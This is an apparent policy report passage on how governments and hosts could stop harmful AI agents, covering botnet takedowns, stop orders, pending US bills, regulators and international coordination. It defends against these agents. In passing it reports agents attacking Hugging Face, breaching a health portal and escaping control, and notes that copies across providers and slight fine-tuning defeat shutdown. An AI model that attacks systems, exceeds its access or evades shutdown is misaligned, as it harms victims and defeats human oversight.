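Removing a harmful website often takes about a day. In 2007, Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University found that half of ordinary phishing sites disappeared within about 20 hours, though the average was 62 hours because some lasted far longer. Sites that criminals moved among many hijacked machines lasted 196 hours on average. These figures are old, and large providers now have much better tools, but a determined deployer could spread an agent across machines in the same way.

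Delay is a bigger problem when an agent has copies at several providers. If an agent runs at five providers, and each independently has an even chance of stopping its copy within 20 hours, the chance that all five will have done so by then is about 3%. Any copy still running may be able to start others. Complaining to each company separately would therefore probably fail, so an order should require every provider to act at the same set time and should stay confidential until then.

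Police and companies have done this with botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The results were large but didn't always last.

- In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm that many spammers used. The world's volume of spam fell by more than half almost at once, but recovered within about four months.
- In October 2020, Microsoft obtained a court order against the TrickBot botnet. It and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 control servers they had first identified. The operators tried to add 59 more, and all but one of those went offline too. TrickBot still kept going for more than a year.
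- In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, another botnet. It returned that November, with help from machines that TrickBot had infected.

The ten months without Emotet were worthwhile, and the four months of less spam probably were too. A takedown raises the criminals' costs and gives defenders time to repair their systems. The TrickBot case also shows the value of repeating the action within days, which a single order with one list of addresses wouldn't allow. Orders should let officials quickly add new machines that the evidence links to the same operator.

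An agent should be easier to shut down than a botnet, because most agents run on a few rented computers that somebody has to pay for, while a botnet's operators start with thousands of infected ones. But an agent is also quicker to restore. A deployer can copy its folder to a new server in minutes, whereas a botnet takes a long time to rebuild. As long as the deployer is free and has money, the agent will probably be back sooner than Emotet was.

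Open-weight models make it easier to restart an agent that has been stopped, since no one can revoke the files. A cloud provider could check for known model files, but it would have to search its customers' disks, and even slight further training changes the files enough to defeat a simple match. An order to stop an agent is more practical if it names the machines, the account and the behaviour instead of the model. If the agent runs on a home computer, police need a warrant for the computer or help from its internet provider.

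### Stopping the agent in the four cases

In Case A, the login to the customer's purchasing system takes seconds, so no official could prevent it. Afterwards, the supplier can close the program on its office computer, and the customer can change the password. If nobody at the supplier answers the phone, the model host could suspend the key. The invoice reminders would stop for a day, which is a minor disruption. Neither bill adds anything useful, because large hosts can already suspend keys.

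A stop order would take the criminal's server in Case B offline, but he might restart the agent elsewhere the same evening. The order should therefore go out with warnings to the pensioners' banks, which can block payments to his accounts wherever the agent runs.

In Case C, switching off only the new machines would leave the architects' drawings untouched, but the thieves could start more machines with the stolen login. The provider should also end every open session on that login and have the architects reset it.

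Shutting down the forgotten agent in Case D would harm almost nobody, so the evidence for doing it needn't be strong. After a few complaints and unanswered reminders, the provider could stop the machine and keep a copy in case the programmer objected. An emergency power would be the wrong tool because the case isn't an emergency.

### Four public jobs

Someone must write the standards, receive incident reports, investigate serious incidents and order agents to stop. These jobs suit different kinds of people. Engineers who write standards and offices that collect candid reports both need companies' cooperation. An investigator has to be free to criticise everyone, including the official who ordered a shutdown or failed to order one. The person who gives the order needs to be available outside working hours and accountable to a judge.

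In American transport safety, separate agencies hold some of these powers. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can demand evidence, but it can't fine an airline or ground its planes. The Federal Aviation Administration can do both, and the Board often criticises it.

The public bodies that deal with advanced AI now have quite different powers:

| Body | What it can make a company do | Who controls it |
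|---|---|---|
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Nothing by its own legal authority, so far as is public | The president |
| NIST's centre | Nothing; it tests models by agreement | The commerce secretary |
| EU AI Office | Hand over documents, submit a general-purpose model for evaluation, and restrict or withdraw it | The European Commission, which takes the formal decisions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; developers give access voluntarily | A government minister |

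Of the four bodies, only the EU AI Office has strong legal powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the developers of general-purpose models, including for ignoring a request to withdraw one. But its powers over developers apply to a whole model in the European market and don't help much with one agent on one server. None of the four is as independent of its government as a central bank usually is.

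The British institute has been useful despite its lack of power. It disclosed its own agents' misbehaviour and published the December hacking results. Companies may give it more access because it can't punish them, but it could not force a developer to cooperate.

Congress might strengthen the American centre or bypass it. The centre already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's legislation would have put it into law with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A House Science Committee bill (2026) would also establish it by statute. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the centre and gives nearly all the act's work to the new under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises this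 approach, but also notes that the centre has lost senior people, including Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, and doubts that a new office would do better.

CISA, which would carry out the Kill Switch Act, is in worse shape. The administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, and the Senate had not confirmed a leader for it since Trump took office. The agency would struggle to judge at short notice whether a model had escaped its developer's control. Even if Congress passed the law quickly, rebuilding the staff would take years.

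The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department too many jobs. The department would write the rules, collect the reports, license the assessors, order the stop and hear the first appeal. If a model approved by a licensed assessor then caused a disaster, the department would be investigating its own judgement. A separate investigator, even one with a staff of thirty, would correct this at little cost.

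### Supervisors and invited investigators

Since July 2026, Britain's financial regulators have directly supervised large cloud providers whose failure could disrupt banks and insurers. The Treasury decides which providers are critical. The Bank of England and the other financial regulators can then demand information from a provider, have outside experts review it, and direct it to act or to stop doing something, without waiting for a bank to complain.

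That regime is meant to do almost the opposite of a stop power, because the regulators want the services to keep running. It also covers only what the providers supply to finance, so the server in Case B falls outside it. Still, it produces officials who know how the big providers work and whom to call, and an emergency power would need them. They would also know which banks depended on a machine before somebody switched it off. Regulators could extend this work to agents by testing how fast a provider can isolate one customer's machines without affecting anyone else's.

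METR and Redwood Research had no legal powers when they examined the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI voluntarily gave them access, and they produced the best public explanation of why the agents attacked. An official inquiry might have spent those weeks arguing about access.

But OpenAI could have refused, and the inquiry's scope was too limited to establish why tests resumed after two warnings. A company with more to hide would presumably invite nobody or set a narrower scope. Relying on consent also works only with companies that care about their reputation among researchers, which probably excludes a small hosting firm with criminal customers.

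Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must admit a licensed assessor, and the assessor's report must note any material records the developer withholds. But the developer chooses which licensed assessor to hire, which creates the same conflict of interest that accountants have with the companies they audit. To counter this, the bill takes away an assessor's licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This might make assessors more willing to criticise the developers that hire them, or it might make them list every conceivable problem to protect themselves. Courts would also do little to correct assessors, since the bill shields them from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

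For serious incidents, it would be better to have an investigator who can demand records and bring in groups such as METR. Their researchers would supply expertise that governments find hard to hire, and the company could not choose the questions.

### The case against new powers

President Trump holds that the government already has enough authority. In its March 2026 policy framework, his administration preferred relying on existing agencies to creating an AI regulator, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The June order partly supports this view, because two of the world's strongest models went offline without any new statute. Police can seize servers with a warrant, courts can issue emergency orders, as they did against TrickBot, and cloud providers can close accounts whenever their terms allow.

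A working kill switch would also carry risks. An official might use it against a company that had annoyed the president, or threaten to use it during a contract dispute. Hackers would have a valuable target if one command could disable a model that hospitals relied on. The Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write their rules, but a poorly planned order could still do more damage than the agent it was meant to stop.

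These objections are strong against a broad power over models but weaker against an order that blocks one server for three days. Existing law may let the government act quickly enough, but it puts few limits on how the government acts. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the June order as an unprecedented use of export law that raises legal questions, because Commerce was controlling only the use of a model. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the court review that other agencies' decisions get. Someone who worries about political abuse should therefore prefer a statute that requires written reasons, expiry dates and oversight by a judge.

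Existing law also doesn't require a developer to be able to stop one account, one ability or one country's users without stopping everyone. Anthropic's experience suggests that even a leading lab may not be ready for the order it receives. Preparing for such orders would cost a large company little and would give officials no new power to abuse.

The FRONTIER Act would take power away from the president. Its emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue over any other attempt. But this limit applies only when the official gives that reason, so a future commerce secretary who wanted to avoid the procedure's deadlines and hearing could cite some other threat to national security and use export law again.

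## Coordination between countries

Suppose a Canadian official wants to stop an agent running on a server in the Netherlands. Her order doesn't bind the Dutch company that owns the server, so she has to persuade the company to act or ask a Dutch official to order it to. She may not know which official to contact, and that official may not have the power to give the order.

The argument for settling such things in advance has three premises:

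1. The deployer, the victim, the machine an agent runs on and the company that owns the machine can be in four different countries.
2. If one country makes its hosts strict, harmful customers can move to a lenient host in another.
3. No country can stop an agent on foreign machines alone.

If all three are true, even excellent national rules leave a country's residents exposed to agents that run elsewhere.

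### Testing the premises

Agents have already crossed borders. Australia has said that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The United States is often one of the countries involved. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, and at the end of 2024 the United States had 54% of the capacity of the largest operators' data centres. AI computing is even more concentrated. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the AI data centres that other organisations used.

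A deal among a few governments could therefore cover most of the machines that run large open-weight models, but a smaller share of the cheap servers that are enough to run a harness.

Criminals move between hosting companies, and sometimes the companies move too. In July 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Aeza Group, a Russian company that rented servers to cybercriminals. By November, the Treasury said, Aeza had tried to rebrand and was using a front company registered in Britain. A lenient host can therefore sometimes operate through a country with stricter rules. Honest customers have less reason to move, since few businesses would transfer their files abroad to avoid an identity check. Hosts in a strict country would probably lose their worst customers first. If those customers gathered at a few hosts elsewhere, email services and banks could treat traffic from those hosts with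 more suspicion.

The third premise has a large exception. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must answer valid American demands for data they control, wherever they store it. An American court could probably also order an American company to switch off a machine it owns in Frankfurt. When the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June, customers everywhere lost them. Peru and Kenya have no such power over AWS or Anthropic. They can block an agent's network address at home, which protects their residents until the address changes but leaves the agent running. American power is also much weaker over Chinese and Russian machines, and over small European hosts with no business in the United States.

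### Five things coordination can mean

| Kind of coordination | What it would do about an agent | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Let two countries describe the same event in the same terms | A voluntary reporting framework |
| Exchange of incident information | Warn a country that an agent has reached its systems | A US-China channel, agreed but not yet described |
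| Mutual recognition of customer checks | Let a host rely on a check done abroad | Nothing general for cloud customers |
| Help in stopping an agent | Get a foreign machine switched off | Police cooperation against crimes |
| Binding treaty | Oblige governments to do any of these | None written for agents |

If countries recognized one another's identity checks, customers would not have to be checked twice. A host in India, for example, could accept a Danish customer's national electronic identity instead of a scan of her passport. But a criminal who got a false identity in a country with weak checks could then use it in every other participating country, so countries would first need a way to review one another's checks.

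The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and creates no specific duty to trace or stop an agent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes much stricter controls, partly modelled on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. It would limit large training runs, which need thousands of chips that inspectors could count. Because inspectors couldn't count agent harnesses, a treaty on agents would have to deal mainly with how governments and hosts respond when an agent causes harm.

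### The US-China incident channel

China and the United States made two commitments on AI during President Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's fact sheet lists the same commitments but calls the technology "Super Intelligence", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify who would run the channel or how they would respond to an incident.

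Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the United States and China to agree on the main dangers of AI, including "uncontrollable agents", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. In November he said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

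Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which doesn't mention the channel. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

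The channel's usefulness for agents will depend on how serious an incident must be to trigger its use. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the July intrusion would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

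The lower threshold seems better because officials who exchange a few minor notices each month will know whom to call and what to ask when a hospital goes offline. With a very high threshold, their first real message might come during a crisis.

Triolo also thinks both governments first need to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement, so its government might have nothing to pass on unless a company volunteered it.

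A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an agent escaped from an American lab, a prompt warning would help, but it might not convince the other government, because a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. The sender should therefore shut the agent down and back the warning with facts the other side can check, such as the agent's network addresses and the logins it used. The sender would be more reluctant to explain which software flaw the agent had exploited, since the other side could use the flaw too.

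The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but this attempt at regular talks did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

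In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' 1998 agreement on military safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. The naval talks have lasted, but with gaps. China cancelled a meeting in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in 2024. If an AI incident line were suspended in the same way, it would be unavailable when the two governments were most likely to suspect each other. Technical staff in direct contact might keep it open longer than diplomats could.

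President Trump has ruled out closer cooperation for now. After the September summit, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to "open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Joint work on models is therefore unlikely, but the two governments could still call each other about an escaped agent.

### Shared advice, forms and tests

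The Five Eyes countries have got further with joint advice. Six of their cybersecurity agencies, including two from the United States, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* dates it to 30 April. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

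In one of their examples, which begins much like Case A, a firm gives a purchasing agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker then breaks into one of the agent's minor tools and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every entry carries the agent's own identity. A firm that followed the advice would have given the agent less access.

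But the guidance doesn't oblige New Zealand's agency to act if Canada's agency reports an agent on a server in Auckland, and it covers only a small group of close allies. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that the EU, the United States and China are building incompatible rules for AI, so a company that follows the rules in one jurisdiction may become liable in another.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out 29 criteria that any country could use as questions on an incident form. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, narrowed the list from 88 possible criteria, according to its staff. The framework is non-binding, and countries can adopt it while keeping their own laws. If Canadian and Dutch officials both used it, they could compare their reports on the same agent without first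 converting between different categories. They would still need to agree on deadlines and on who sends the report to whom.

The OECD also runs a public incident monitor, which collects news stories. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts them into 14 themes. Because the monitor relies on press coverage, it can't pick up an event that only the company knows about. It would have missed OpenAI's agents using their message board in May.

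The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, starting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises research, and governments discuss policy in the dialogue. Neither can make binding rules, but countries without large data centres can take part in both. A binding UN rule is unlikely soon, since Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports. His administration does sign voluntary texts, and the United States and China both endorsed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies this year, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

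In November 2024, the AI institutes and offices of ten governments formed a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founders include Kenya, Japan, the UK, the US and the EU, but not China. In 2025 several members jointly tested agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking, and ran some of the tests in several languages. Testing in several languages is useful because an agent that refuses a fraudulent request in English may not refuse it in Swahili. The network has no power to trace or stop an agent. When AISI's own agents left material on GitHub, the institute dealt directly with GitHub.

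### What the Financial Action Task Force can teach

For more than 30 years, governments have pressed one another to make businesses check their customers. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its 40 recommendations include identifying customers and the owners of companies. Assessors from other countries review each country's laws and how well they work in practice. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" if they have promised to fix them, and the worst on a "black list".

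Countries follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which aren't a treaty, largely because foreign banks and investors avoid countries on FATF's lists. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being put on the grey list reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the standards, although FATF has only about 40 members.

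Countries have found it much easier to pass the laws than to make them work. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% ten years earlier. But only 9% were effectively preventing criminals from hiding behind companies, which fits the shell-company experiments described earlier. FATF is also slow with new technology. It extended its standards to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019, and six years later most of the countries it had assessed still fell short. Rules for agents would need to spread much faster because open-weight models are catching up quickly.

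A version for agents could start with a short standard requiring hosts to be able to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, to keep connection records, and to answer a credible complaint within a day. Assessors should test hosts as well as read the laws. They could rent servers under false names, run a harmless program that behaves like an attack, complain about it and time the response. Renting from 50 hosts at $20 each would cost $1,000, plus staff time.

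Failing would have to carry a penalty. Listing individual hosts would be fairer than listing a whole country, which would punish thousands of good hosts for one bad one. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus already publishes a list of networks that it advises others to block completely. Model hosts could similarly demand more proof of identity from customers whose requests come from a listed host. A listed host would need a quick way to get off the list after improving, because some of its customers would be honest.

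### Contact points that never close

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, helps police with individual investigations. The roughly 80 countries that have joined must each outlaw certain acts, including hacking and computer fraud. This makes it easier for police to help one another, because many countries won't assist with something that isn't a crime at home. Each country must also keep a contact point open 24 hours a day.

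If Canadian police trace a crime to a Dutch server, they can ask the Dutch contact point to have the host preserve the data before the customer deletes it. The data must be kept for at least 60 days while Canada prepares a formal request to see it. This arrangement works because it separates preservation, which is urgent but reveals little, from disclosure, which is more intrusive and needs more legal scrutiny.

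That second step is slow. A 2014 review by the convention's committee found that countries usually took between six months and two years to answer formal requests. A 2022 protocol would let investigators ask foreign companies directly for a customer's details, but three years later it still lacked the five ratifications it needed to take effect. China, India and Russia haven't joined the convention. More than 60 countries, including China and Russia, signed a newer UN convention on cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025. It has its own round-the-clock contact points, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and human rights groups fear that governments will use it to pursue their critics.

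The Budapest system has two gaps in dealing with agents. First, it deals with crimes, so if nobody meant an agent to break into a foreign company, as in the Hugging Face case, police abroad might doubt that they could help. Second, preserving a disk doesn't stop the agent running from it.

Contact points for agents should be able to request a temporary block on a machine's outgoing connections by giving evidence of what the machine did, without having to show that anyone committed a crime. The block could last three days, after which the host country's law would determine what happened next. Each contact point would need an engineer on call as well as a police officer.

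A system of contact points between countries would have to verify who is sending each request. In 2021, according to Bloomberg, Apple and Meta gave customers' details to hackers who posed as police and forged emergency requests. An AI agent could write such a request in any language. Contact points should sign their messages with keys exchanged beforehand, so that a criminal can't use the system to shut down a competitor or a hospital.

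### Imposing one country's rules through chips and companies

The United States could avoid much of this diplomacy by setting conditions on what it sells. Its November rule on remote access already gives some foreign data centres a reason to ask who their customers are. The US government could also bar data centres from buying advanced American chips unless they can isolate a customer's machine within an hour of a valid request. A big operator that needs those chips would probably comply within months, whereas a treaty could take a decade.

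Conditions on American chips would do little about agents that don't need advanced chips, and each new condition makes Chinese alternatives more attractive to customers. China's foreign and commerce ministries oppose the remote-access rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times reports that Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy because China is developing its own, though he thinks China is probably "many years behind". If he is right, the conditions could work for some time.

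American demands can also conflict with local law. The EU's data protection law limits when companies can give personal data to a foreign court or agency without an international agreement. A European host might have to choose between losing its chip supply and breaking EU law. The US would also be in a weak position to demand identity checks from hosts in Malaysia or Brazil while it generally doesn't require them from American hosts.

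### Countries that rent their computing power

A better system for switching off servers is also a threat to any government that keeps its tax records on an American company's machines. In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended services to the company. Nayara lost access to its own email, although India had imposed no such sanctions. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

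Stricter rules could also make foreign companies abandon small markets. When banks came under pressure over money laundering, many closed the accounts they held for banks in poorer countries, partly because checking them cost more than the business was worth. The number of active correspondent banks, which make payments for banks abroad, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Cloud providers might similarly refuse customers from a country whose identity documents are hard to verify. Programmers in Malawi, for example, could lose access because of a rule their government had no part in writing.

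These are good reasons to limit a stop system, but they don't remove the need for one. Agents also harm people in countries that rent their computing power from abroad, and most of these countries cannot order an American or Chinese cloud company to act. They should have a say in the standards and the same right as the United States to request a block. Except in an emergency, the host's government should also have to warn another government before cutting off that government's public services. In return, these countries would have to respond quickly to complaints about hosts on their own territory. Otherwise a lenient host could use its country's objections to foreign control to avoid acting on complaints.

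### Case B across borders

Suppose the pensioners in Case B live in Canada, the server belongs to a small Dutch company, and the criminal is in Brazil. All three countries are parties to the Budapest Convention. A Canadian bank notices several similar frauds, and the police trace the emails to the Dutch server.

The Canadian contact point asks its Dutch counterpart to have the host preserve the disk and connection records. The host can then close the account under its own terms of service. If the agent sends 2,000 emails a day and these steps take two days, it sends another 4,000. If the host refuses to act without a formal request and that request takes six months, the agent could send about 365,000. Most of the benefit comes from the quick contact between the two countries, and the slower formal request is used to build a case against the criminal.

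The host's records contain a false name, a prepaid card and logins from IP addresses in Brazil. Canada needs to make a second request to find out who was using those addresses, and the Brazilian internet provider may no longer have its records if the request arrives late. The Dutch contact point should therefore alert Brazil at once, as well as sending its findings to Canada.

Meanwhile the criminal starts a copy of the agent on a server in India. India isn't a party to the convention, so Canada has to use an older treaty on legal assistance, Interpol or some other route. The Indian host is harder to reach than the Dutch one was, but it is more likely to have useful records because India makes hosts check customers' names.

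The US-China channel would probably not have helped if the criminal had been in China and the pensioners in the United States, since a bank fraud is unlikely to count as a serious AI incident. Ordinary police work might have done better. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries' cooperation against telecommunications and online fraud had produced good results, according to Xinhua. Police who already work together on fraud don't need a new agreement to pursue a fraudster who uses an agent, but they need to reach the host before he moves the agent again.
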